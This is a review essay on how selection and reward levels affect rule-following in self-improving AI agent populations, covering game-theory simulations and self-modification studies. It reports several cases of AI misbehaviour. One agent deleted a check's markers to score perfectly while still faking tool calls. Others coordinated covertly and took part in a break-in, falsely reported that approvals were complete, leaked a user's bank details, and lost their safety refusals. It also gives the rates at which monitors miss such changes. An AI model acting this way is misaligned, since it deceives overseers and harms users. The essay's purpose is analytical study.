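# How the level at which agents are rewarded shapes rule-following in self-improving populations

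## Populations, fitness, rules and the three levels of reward

Developers increasingly improve AI agents by a process similar to breeding. A program makes altered copies of an agent, scores each copy on a set of tasks, and builds the next round from the copies that did well. An agent here is a language model or other trained system, together with the instructions, memory and tools that let it carry out a task over many steps. Agents often work in teams and usually under rules, such as a law, a company policy, an instruction to leave the test files alone, or an agreement about how much of a shared resource each agent may use.

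In such a process, someone has to decide whether to count the results of the single agent, its team, or the whole system of teams. This choice affects rule-following because following a rule often puts the agent at a disadvantage while benefiting its teammates or strangers. If a developer copies agents purely on their own results, rule-followers may fall behind. If the developer copies whole teams based on team results, a team whose members do their share may come out ahead, but so may a team that cheats the others.

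Fitness is the score that decides which agents, groups or rules go into the next round. The level of selection is the unit that receives this score, whether an agent, a group or a whole system. The level of reward is the unit whose results are used to compute an agent's learning signal during its training. A developer can set the two levels differently, for instance by training agents on their team's results and then keeping the agents with the best individual scores.

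### The three conditions for selection

*The Units of Selection*, by the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), sets out the three conditions usually given for selection: individuals must differ, the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. None of these conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI agents will meet all three.

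Variants of a model arise easily. A corporation that wants profit and a private person who wants an assistant will adapt the same model in different ways. Self-modification loops are also designed to produce variety, and they leave behind what *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes as a growing population of agent variants.

Inheritance is easier for software than for animals, since a program can copy a file exactly. Hendrycks points out that exact copying isn't necessary, because the Price equation, biology's general formula for how selection shifts a trait, requires only some resemblance between one round and the next. Imitating an earlier agent creates such a resemblance, as does training a new model from scratch on an old dataset. Agents can also inherit learning. A mouse that learns a maze doesn't bear pups that know it, but a copied agent can keep its parent's memory and updated weights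 (the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour). Population-based training, which overwrites weak agents with altered copies of strong ones, relies on this. Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that a population with fixed inherited behaviour can take arbitrarily long to adapt if well-suited individuals are rare at the start, and that inherited learning removes this dependence on the starting population.

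That leaves differential copying. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) give everyday cases in *Alignment by Socialization*. A training loop keeps the instances (running copies of a model) that earned reward and drops the others. Customers do much the same when they rehire whichever instance finished their last job, as does a platform when it bans an instance for breaking a rule. Selection can also be weak. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each run an assistant. After every round, each user compares earnings with one random peer and may copy that peer's set-up. The probability of copying is 50 per cent if the two earned the same and rises to about 73 per cent if the peer earned more by the widest possible margin.

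Hendrycks concludes that selection will tend to favour selfish agents. The three conditions guarantee only that some traits will spread. His conclusion also relies on premises about competition between companies and states, and about why the mechanisms that sustain altruism among humans might fail for AI. Which traits spread depends on what behaviour leads to copying and on which agents are copied as a result.

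### One turn of a self-improvement loop

A self-improving agent runs or takes part in a loop that changes its weights, prompts, memory, tools or code, and those changes persist. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "improver" for the part of the loop that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The improver takes the current version of something, along with feedback on how it performed, and returns the next version.

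The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues built to improve coding agents (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025), is a convenient example. It starts from a single agent, a language model with frozen weights wrapped in Python code that supplies its tools. One turn goes as follows.

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its own past tests, proposes one new feature, and writes that feature into its own code. The result is a child.
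2. The child attempts tasks from a coding benchmark, ten to begin with and more if it does well.
3. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive. If not, the program discards it.
4. The program picks the next parent. A high benchmark score raises an agent's chances, and so does having few children already.

Eighty turns of the loop raised the best agent's success rate from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repair tasks in real software repositories. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), this differs from ordinary tuning because the loop retains a modified agent, which then takes part in the next cycle. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the word "recursive" only when gains strengthen the capacity to produce further gains, not for repetition alone.

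Fitness enters this loop at two points, the entry test and the choice of parent, and neither checks whether the agent followed its instructions. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its close relatives also keep their scoring criterion fixed outside the loop, and *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lists reward hacking (raising the score without doing what the score stands for) among the results of doing so. In the model that Lo and Zhao analyse, an agent that tries more variants against a wrong target only reaches the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps rising.

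### Four questions to keep apart

Descriptions of these systems often fail to separate four questions: whose results train the agent, whose results decide which agents go forward, what passes to the next round, and whom the rule protects. Biologists have had similar trouble in their long dispute over "units of selection". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* finds four distinct questions behind that dispute, though not quite the same four. One of its distinctions, between what interacts with the environment and what is passed on, applies directly here. A deer lives or dies in its environment, but the next generation receives its genes.

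Training changes an agent's weights using a reward signal, which may reflect the agent's own result, its team's, or the system's. Many recent self-improvement loops don't include such training. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, does not change its model's weights, so it has a level of selection but no level of reward.

Almost anything can be passed on. Liu and colleagues list the model, the surrounding "harness" of workflows, memory, skills and tools, the agent's environment, and the improver. Whether a rule survives depends partly on where it is stored. A loop that rewrites prompts can delete a rule written in the prompt. A rule trained into the weights should survive a new prompt, though further training may weaken it. One group can also copy another's written rules. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, a user copies a peer's choice of model and general attitude, "Collective"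 or "Selfish", and then draws a new strategy to match, so the exact behaviour that earned the money isn't passed on.

A rule may protect teammates ("do your share"), other teams ("stay within your quota"), outsiders ("don't pollute") or the people running the tests ("don't edit the test"). By itself, selection on team results supports only rules that benefit the team following them.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) shows why these need to be kept distinct. It treats a group of agents as "the fundamental evolutionary unit", but its algorithm selects individual agents and uses the group only for sharing. The algorithm ranks each agent by its own coding performance multiplied by the square root of a novelty score, and takes the top two as parents. The parents pool their logs and code changes, then each writes its own child, and each child enters the archive on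 its own merits. The method works well, scoring 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the benchmark, against 56.7 for a Darwin Gödel Machine baseline. But because selection is individual, the results provide no evidence about how group selection affects rule-following.

### Cooperation, compliance and apparent compliance

Cooperation means making oneself worse off to benefit one's group. Compliance, or rule-following, means doing what a stated or shared rule requires, even when breaking it would earn the agent more reward. A rule may require cooperation, forbid it or have no bearing on it.

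*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) gives an example of compliance. A purchasing agent in a simulated company has to buy toner cartridges. The cheapest vendor charges $2,800 and delivers in two days. State regulation requires an environmental certificate, and the cheapest vendor that has one charges $5,200 and takes a week. Complying means buying from the certified vendor, which costs the company an extra $2,400 for the sake of people outside it. An agent devoted only to its employer would buy the cheaper cartridges. How firmly a model complies can depend on small details. Gemini 3 Flash followed the rule in every trial when given a plain command, but in only 34 per cent of trials after a note that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400.

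Agents can also cooperate while breaking rules. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks in isolated environments. Brennan and colleagues recount that the agents found a package registry they could all reach, turned it into a message board, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents helped others without benefiting themselves. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

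Apparent compliance is behaviour that passes the check while breaking the rule. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from writing out fictitious tool calls as if they had run a tool. Their detector relied on special markers in the logs, and they instructed the agents not to change the markers. One agent removed the marker logging and got a perfect score of 2.0 while still inventing tool calls. Another agent had partly fixed the problem but scored only 1.67, so a loop that selects on this score would select the agent that cheated. Hendrycks makes the general point that a product can be adopted because it is useful or because it only appears useful.

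### The public goods game

A small game brings the three levels of reward together. Economists call it the public goods game, and Willis and colleagues use it to test language models. Each of *n* players holds one unit and either contributes it to a common pot or keeps it. The pot grows by a factor *k*, and all *n* players share it equally, including those who put nothing in. If *c* players contribute, then

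- a contributor receives *kc/n*;
- a non-contributor receives *kc/n* + 1.

Suppose the rule is "contribute". A player who breaks it keeps 1 unit and loses *k/n*, its own share of what its contribution would have produced. Breaking the rule therefore gains the player 1 − *k/n*, whatever the others do. With *k* = 2 the numbers are these:

| Group size | Each earns if all contribute | Each earns if none does | A lone breaker earns | Each other player then earns | Breaker's gain |
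|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 2 | 1 | 2.97 | 1.97 | 0.97 |

This is a social dilemma because each player gains by defecting, though all do better if none does. The dilemma is worse in the larger group because the rule-breaker gains nearly twice as much as in the smaller one, while each of the others loses only 0.03, which would be easy to miss.

Under individual reward, each agent learns from its own payoff, so it learns to break the rule whenever *n* exceeds *k*. Individual selection can favour breaking the rule even when *n* is below *k*, because it compares an agent's payoff with those of other agents and not with what the agent would have earned by complying. Within any group, a breaker earns exactly 1 more than a contributor. When *n* = 2 and *k* = 3, a player who breaks the rule against a contributor reduces its own payoff from 3 to 2.5, so a learner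 that maximises its own payoff would comply. But the contributor's payoff falls to 1.5, so a selector that compares only these two players would copy the breaker.

Team reward gives every member the group's total, which is *n* + (*k* − 1)*c*. With *k* = 2, one breach lowers the total from 8 to 7 in a group of four and from 128 to 127 in a group of 64, so no agent can gain by breaking the rule. But a single agent's conduct changes a large group's score by only a small fraction, which makes credit assignment (working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result) hard. Team selection has a related weakness. A group of four with one breaker averages 1.75, so it loses to a fully compliant group, which averages 2. But it beats a group with two breakers, and selection then copies its free-rider along with everyone else.

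System reward is the sum of all groups' payoffs. With sixteen groups of four, it is 128 under full compliance and 127 with one breach. A developer with only one system can use it as a training signal, but selection requires a second system, or at least an earlier version of the same one, so that there is variation to select from.

In the plain game, team and system reward favour the same behaviour, because a group's actions affect only its own members. Suppose every contribution also takes 3 units from other groups, as when a team's joint project pollutes its neighbours' water. A contribution still adds 1 to its own group's total, but the system loses 2, so a sensible rule would be "do not contribute". Team reward now favours breaking the rule, while system reward favours following it. Individual reward also produces compliance, but only because agents are free-riding on their own team.

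## Selecting each agent on its own score

Selection on individual results can happen without anyone trying to improve the population. If people who run AI assistants occasionally compare earnings, and some switch to whatever a better-paid acquaintance uses, the profitable set-ups spread. Game theorists model this as payoff-based imitation, which Willis and colleagues use in their simulation of 512 users.

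### The copying rule

One generation runs as follows. Every agent plays some games and adds up its payoffs. It then meets one other agent, drawn at random, and compares totals. It copies that peer with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × payoff gap)),

where the payoff gap is the peer's score minus the agent's own. Last comes mutation: a few agents change type at random whatever their score, so a type that has died out can return.

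The formula is the Fermi function from statistical mechanics. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, used it to describe every strength of selection with a single equation. The number *β* sets how much scores matter. At *β* = 0, the chance of copying is 50 per cent whatever the scores, and the population drifts randomly. When *β* is very large, the agent with the lower score always copies the one with the higher. At intermediate values, agents sometimes copy a peer with a lower score. If the peer is one point ahead, the chance of copying is 56 per cent at *β* = 0.25, 73 per cent at *β* = 1 and 98 per cent at *β* = 4.

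### Why a costly rule declines

If half of a large population follows the rule "contribute" in the public goods game, and groups of four form at random, each agent can expect 1.5 contributors among its three group-mates. With a multiplier *k* of 2, their contributions bring it 0.75. A follower also gets back 0.5 from its own contribution and ends with 1.25, while a breaker keeps its unit and ends with 1.75. The difference of 0.5 is the breaker's gain of 1 − *k/n* from the previous section, and it is the same whatever share of the population follows the rule.

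At *β* = 1, a follower who meets a breaker switches with probability 62 per cent, and a breaker who meets a follower with probability 38 per cent. If every agent earned the average for its type, one generation would reduce the share of followers from 50 per cent to 44, or to 39 in groups of 64. Breakers always have this advantage, so the share of followers keeps falling until they are so rare that mutation adds new ones as fast as they are lost.

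Even a weak preference for higher scores makes cooperators much less likely to take over a population. Traulsen and colleagues consider a population of 20 in which everyone plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against everyone else, and defectors always score 21 points more than cooperators. By their formula, ten cooperators have a 50 per cent chance of taking over under pure drift, but only 11 per cent when the strength of selection, *β*, is 0.01, and less than one in a billion when it is 0.1.

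Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, proved a more general limit. If every defector outscores every cooperator whenever both are present, and mutation favours neither, then under Fermi copying cooperators cannot average more than half the population in the long run. Drift alone would give half. The public goods game meets the first condition when the whole population shares one pot. Everyone receives an equal share of the pot, so the pot and its multiplier cancel out when two players' scores are compared. Raising the multiplier therefore does not increase cooperation, even once *k* exceeds *n*, as in the earlier two-player example.

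Foster and colleagues also studied agents that compare their payoff with what the other action would have earned them, and these agents can exceed the ceiling. A developer who keeps the top-ranked agents is instead comparing agents with each other, and that kind of comparison can't exceed it.

### Five hundred users and their assistants

Willis and colleagues applied this scheme to programs written by language models. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to describe a strategy for a game and then turn the description into a short program. Half the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy and half for a "Selfish" one, using synonyms such as "altruistic" and "opportunistic" so that the result would not depend on a single word. This produced 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all. Having the programs play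 the games instead of the models makes a population of hundreds feasible.

There were three games, each lasting 20 rounds, and players saw only how many of the others had cooperated in the round before.

- In the public goods game, *k* was 2.
- In the collective risk game, a player either contributes its unit or keeps it, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. The best outcome is for exactly half to do so.
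- In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows. A restrained player takes half as much as a greedy one. If everyone is greedy in the first round, the stock is gone for good.

In each generation, every user played four games in randomly drawn groups and then applied the copying rule at *β* = 1. A user's model and attitude each had a 0.25 per cent chance of mutating. The simulation ran 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is on a scale from 0, the lowest total the game allows, to 100, the highest.

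| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Common pool | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

In large groups the outcome was bad in all three games. GPT-5.4 Mini with a Selfish prompt came to make up 65 per cent of users in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective risk game. Outcomes were much better in small groups, though the Collective shares there make selection look more favourable to cooperation than it was. Mutation assigns the two attitudes evenly, so a population without selection would average 50 per cent Collective. Compared with that baseline, selection worked against the Collective prompt in five of the six settings and only mildly favoured it in the sixth.

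The 56 per cent in the sixth setting doesn't contradict the ceiling, because Foster and colleagues' proof requires every defector to outscore every cooperator. When a population is split into many groups, a defector in a bad group can score lower than a cooperator in a good one.

The share of Collective prompts is also a poor measure of how agents behave. When Willis and colleagues raised *β* to 4, the Collective share in the small-group common pool game fell from 56 to 12 per cent, yet welfare rose from 91 to 94. Gemini with a Selfish prompt had taken over 87 per cent of the population, and in groups of four its "selfish" programs left enough of the stock for it to regrow. Cooperative behaviour can therefore persist even when the prompts meant to produce it mostly disappear. The agents had no rule to obey, so the experiment is evidence about cooperation, and about compliance only where a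 rule requires cooperation.

### Lucky groups or reciprocity

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because of group selection, which has its own section below. By chance, some groups of four will consist entirely of Collective users. If those groups earn far more than the rest, their members get copied, even though Collective users tend to lose out in mixed groups. When half the population is Collective, about 1 in 16 groups of four will be all Collective, compared with about 1 in 18 quintillion groups of 64.

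Random grouping counts against this explanation. A Selfish user is as likely as a Collective one to land among three Collective group-mates, and if those three contribute regardless, the Selfish user earns more there. Lucky groups could still outweigh this advantage if very high scores had a disproportionate effect on copying, but here they hardly do. Willis and colleagues rescale each user's total to lie between 0 and 1, and over that range, with *β* = 1, the Fermi curve is nearly a straight line. A gap of 0.5 gives a copying probability of 62.2 per cent, compared with 62.5 on a straight line. The review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) describes the same flattening for weak selection in general. On a straight line only average earnings matter, and users who keep the unit earn more on average.

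Willis and colleagues ran a check that supports the same conclusion. They raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16. They say that selection between groups acts on the differences in score that come from lucky groups, and that playing more games averages those differences away. The Collective shares in groups of four barely changed, from 40, 18 and 56 per cent to 40, 19 and 54 per cent.

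Reciprocity is the obvious alternative explanation, because it predicts the same difference between small and large groups. The arithmetic above assumes that group-mates contribute the same amount whatever a player does, but most of these programs respond to what others contribute. The most typical Collective program from GPT-5.4 Mini contributes in the first round and then continues only if at least half the group contributed in the previous round. The one from Claude Haiku 4.5 always contributes after a round in which at least half its opponents did, and becomes less likely to contribute as that number falls. Even the typical Selfish programs sometimes contribute in the middle of a game when enough others have. Because a group stays together for 20 rounds, contributing now can lead others to contribute later. A contribution has much more influence in a group of four, where each player is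 one of three opponents the others see, than in a group of 64, where each is one of 63.

In the public goods game, reciprocity doesn't change the ranking inside a group. Everyone gets the same share of the pot, so whoever kept the most units finishes first. A Collective user can get ahead in the population only by being in better groups on average. The disagreement is over whether those groups are better by luck or because the user's contributions kept the others contributing.

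An experiment could test whether reciprocity sustains the Collective share in groups of four by replacing each program with an unresponsive one that contributes at the same average rate. Groups would still vary by chance, but no player could influence another. If the Collective share then collapsed, reciprocity had been sustaining it. A second experiment could keep the responsive programs but remove the chance variation by giving every group the same mix of attitudes, as nearly as four seats allow. This would slightly handicap Collective users, since each would meet fewer Collective users than a Selfish user would, so their survival would be stronger evidence for reciprocity.

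If luck sustains rule-following in small teams, it might be enough for developers to keep teams small and reshuffle them often. If reciprocity sustains it, agents need to stay together for a while and see what the others did, and small teams do not help sustain a rule whose violations nobody can observe.

### A game that depends on reputation

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) replaced repeat meetings with reputation. Twelve agents, all running the same model, start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs them up, and one member of each pair, the donor, decides how much to give the other. The recipient gets double that amount. No two agents meet twice, so the recipient can't repay the donor directly. But the donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the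 round before, and so on up to three steps back.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which studies a similar game with the same ban on second meetings, explains that self-interested agents will therefore give only if the community develops indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. In the textbook version, the donor gives up *c*, the recipient gains *b*, and the donor knows the recipient's record with probability *q*. Giving only to those with a good record keeps free-riders from spreading if *qb* > *c*. If a gift is worth twice as much to the recipient as the donor gives up, donors must know the record more than half the time.

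Selection in this experiment is strictly individual. The six agents with the most resources survive, and six new ones write their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times for each of three models, with ten generations in each run.

Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several promising runs ended in a crash. In a pair of sampled strategies, Claude's opening gift rose from 40 per cent of its resources in the first generation to 62 per cent in the tenth, while GPT-4o's fell from 20 to 6. But Claude's runs varied, with cooperation taking off in three and failing in two. The first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of its resources in the three successful runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two failures.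 Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails if initial generosity is below some threshold, which is plausible, but five runs can't establish it.

Selection on individual scores can sustain cooperation. In the public goods arithmetic, others treat followers and breakers alike, so breakers score higher by the amount they save. When agents' records are visible, generous agents receive more. Cutting the record from three steps to one weakened the rise in cooperation for Claude and eliminated the small rise for Gemini, which is consistent with reputation causing the rise.

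Selection may not explain all of the change in cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Cooperation could therefore rise or fall simply because each model tends to edit strategies in one direction, regardless of which agents survive. The researchers say that ruling this out would require comparing new agents against a fixed background population, which they left for later work.

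### Do the models already know the game?

Language models are trained on textbooks that describe public goods games and donor games, so their play may repeat known results. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises this objection to an experiment in which pairs of models earned points for choosing the same word, and whole populations settled on a shared one. Barrie and Törnberg showed the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it reminded them of. Most identified a coordination game and the best move after a success, and many also predicted that the players would converge. A population that appears to discover a convention may therefore be reproducing its training data. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the labels would help, since the structure of the game would stay recognisable. They would prefer to test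 models on a game that is absent from their training data, but such a game is hard to invent.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the word experiment, argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that a model that recognised their game still couldn't tell which word would win, because all the words carry the same reward. They also found that a small committed minority could overturn an established word, which is hard to explain if the agents were following a memorised script. But they chose that game because it has no best answer, and they accept that games with a known optimal strategy are more vulnerable to data leakage. In informal trials of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other may refuse, most models' responses stated that they were drawing on the published literature.

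This defence doesn't cover the donor game or the public goods game, which do have a best move under the standard analysis. Vallinder and Hughes concede that a game may be more common in one model's training data than in another's, which might account for some of the differences they found. In the experiment by Willis and colleagues, the prompt is headed "N-Player Public Goods Game", so the model doesn't have to recognise the game.

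How much damage this knowledge does depends on where it enters the experiment. In the simulation of 512 users, it affects the programs that the models write. The typical Selfish program defects in the last round, as textbooks advise. It can't affect the copying, which is arithmetic on scores. Strategies written for an unfamiliar situation might well change the exact shares in the table, but the pressure against contributing in large groups would remain. The donor game is more vulnerable because every generation brings in new agents that know the game and the goal, and know that the best half will survive. Still, familiarity with a game doesn't lead every model to play it the same way. In Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when the results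 were disastrous for them.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) adds that the experimenters set the agents' goal. Vallinder and Hughes tell each agent to finish with as many units as possible, so the payoffs largely determine the results. A purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" while staying helpful to the supplier has no such number to maximise. Anagnou and Salge propose running matched versions of a task, one with explicit payoffs and one with only a loose instruction, to find out what models prioritise unprompted. The criticism has less force for a self-improvement loop, where a developer does supply a score. But the agents there may have no information about that score, and selection doesn't require them to have any.

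*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested selection of each agent on its own score. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their system prompts, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each answer earned 100 units of currency. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost 1. New agents, each with a rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt, replaced those that went bankrupt. Neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts was told how the market paid. The agents also had no memory and got no feedback, so they had no game to recognise or strategise about.

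Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the first market. In the second, it fell from 37 to 10 per cent, and output fell from 309 to 160 tokens per question. The surviving prompts in the second market contained lines like "You are a silent calculator". Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control that the donor game lacks, a population in which the program removed agents and chose parents at random. Accuracy in that population rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With ten runs, that rise could be chance. If the rewriting had any bias, though, it was towards longer and better answers, and selection on token costs overrode it.

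The market involves no social dilemma or stated rule, so it can't support the results on cooperation, but it does show a way of losing good conduct that the game experiments do not. The second market didn't reward agents for being wrong. Accuracy disappeared because it takes work, and work uses tokens. Following many rules also takes work, such as checking a supplier's certificate before buying. If a loop counts this effort against its agents and never verifies the certificate, checking could disappear in the same way, even if no agent gains from the breach itself or knows it is under selection.

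## How agents that rewrite themselves lose rules

An agent can lose a rule without any competitor if it changes itself in a way that helps with one task, keeps the change, and later applies it where it does harm. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving a personal assistant running on Grok 4.3. While handling paperwork, the assistant wrote itself a permanent instruction to include the user's member ID, group number, employer and providers in all insurance and form-filling work. Later the user requested a casual message telling a friend that she might be late for dinner, and asked for the full picture, including insurance and banking details. The assistant put her insurance numbers, bank account number and routing number into the message. An otherwise identical assistant that could not change itself handled the same request safely.

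The stored instruction was reasonable for insurance forms. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) say that legitimate material typically becomes unsafe in this way, when an agent keeps it for longer, gives it more authority or applies it more widely than the original situation justified. They point out that a change's success in one case is evidence that it is useful, but does not authorize broader use.

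Selection still happens in such a lineage, but among possible changes to the agent instead of among rival agents. The agent considers several changes and keeps those that seem to help, usually based on feedback from its own tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of fitness signal in its definition of a self-evolving agent, so a program that merely saves every conversation doesn't count. If the feedback covers only whether the task got done, the agent can keep a change that weakens a rule as easily as one that doesn't. Chen and colleagues say the resulting drift is possible but not inevitable.

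### What the next version inherits

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues looked for this kind of drift, which they call misevolution, in four things an agent can pass to its next version: weights, memory, tools and workflow.

To study agents that update their own weights, Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, in which a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. Every model became less safe, even though the self-made problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten, they found that safety declined gradually. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, which was still below its share before self-training.

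Memory can make an agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when its weights don't change. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds repairing software and summarising the strategies that worked. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for malicious code before this, but only 54.4 per cent with the summaries in its prompt. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised refusals to 66.9 per cent. The paper also reports that web and household agents with fixed weights became less safe as their memories grew.

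Controller instructions are files of standing orders that an agent reads at the start of every task. Das and colleagues found that a new order containing "always" or "all future" often overrode the safety notice at the top of the file. The original rule can therefore remain in the file unchanged after the agent has stopped following it. One assistant wrote that when a task needed approval, it should assume the standard delegation limits applied. It later told a vendor's coordinator that internal approvals were complete.

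Tools can hide the loss of a rule completely. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool to strip names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which someone could use to re-identify the patients. Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, agents that made a tool in the first task and had a chance to reuse it in the second behaved unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average. This figure has no baseline, so it can't show that the agents lost a rule they once followed.

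In a related test, the agents may not have had a clear rule in the first place. Shao and colleagues offered them popular software projects with hidden malicious code, and the most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.28 per cent of them. After the researchers added an instruction to refuse unsafe projects, it refused 69.0 per cent.

An optimiser rearranged the steps of a coding agent over 20 rounds to raise its coding score, and the agent's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The winning workflow generated three answers and then combined them, and Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to keep detailed answers, including harmful ones. If each attempt independently refused 36.3 per cent of the time, all three would refuse only 4.8 per cent of the time, close to the measured rate. The underlying model need not have become more likely to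 write malware on any one attempt, because the workflow gave it three chances to comply and then tended to discard the refusals.

Where a change is stored also affects whether anyone can catch it. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before its answer goes out. In tests on Kimi K2.5, it stopped 90.0 per cent of harmful outputs from agents that had changed their controller files and 88.9 per cent from those that had changed their memory, but only 54.8 per cent from those that had changed their tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the code it calls. One tool, for example, removed private details only if the agent requested it.

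### Small losses over many versions

Suppose an agent loses 1 per cent of its remaining compliance in each round of self-modification. After *n* rounds it keeps 0.99ⁿ of the original level, which is 90 per cent after 10 rounds, about 60 per cent after 50 and 37 per cent after 100. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a similar calculation in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. In his example, an alignment method that is 99.9 per cent accurate falls to roughly 95 per cent after 50 generations and around 60 per cent after 500.

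Two different processes can produce the same average. Every lineage might follow the rule slightly less each round, or each lineage might have a 1 per cent risk per round of dropping the rule entirely. In the second case, after 50 rounds about 60 lineages in 100 comply fully and 40 don't comply at all. Regular tests would give warning of a gradual decline, but a lineage that drops the rule all at once can pass every test until it does.

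Shao and colleagues found that their self-trained models declined gradually, while a customer-service agent with a growing memory behaved steadily for more than 50 rounds and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. This was one simulated run with ten test questions at each check, so it shows that a single event can be enough to cause a collapse, but not how often that happens.

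The calculation also assumes that lost compliance is never restored. If each round restored 5 per cent of the missing compliance and destroyed 1 per cent of what remained, compliance would settle at 5/(5 + 1), or 83 per cent, instead of falling towards zero. Whether a lineage loses a rule in the long run therefore depends as much on the rate of restoration as on the rate of loss.

### The Alignment Tipping Process

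Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, measured how quickly experience can undo training. They tried two methods of training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a Python tool for mathematics. DPO (direct preference optimisation) shows a model pairs of answers and trains it towards the preferred one. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model answer each problem several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. They gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for using the tool.

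The weights then stayed fixed. The agent solved easy problems, kept a record of its rewards, and then faced a hard problem. Using the tool reduced the reward by 0.7 units and reasoning without it reduced the reward by 0.2, while a correct answer to an easy problem added 1.2. The model could reliably solve easy problems alone, so skipping the tool on them earned 1.0 instead of 0.5. The table shows results on the hard problems with no earlier experience and after five rounds.

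| Model | Tool use at start | Tool use after 5 rounds | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The GRPO model ended up using the tool less than the model without the extra training. The figures for the GRPO model look more like a steady, compounding loss than the tipping point Han and colleagues describe. It lost between 17 and 28 per cent of its remaining tool use in every round, about twenty times the 1 per cent in the example above.

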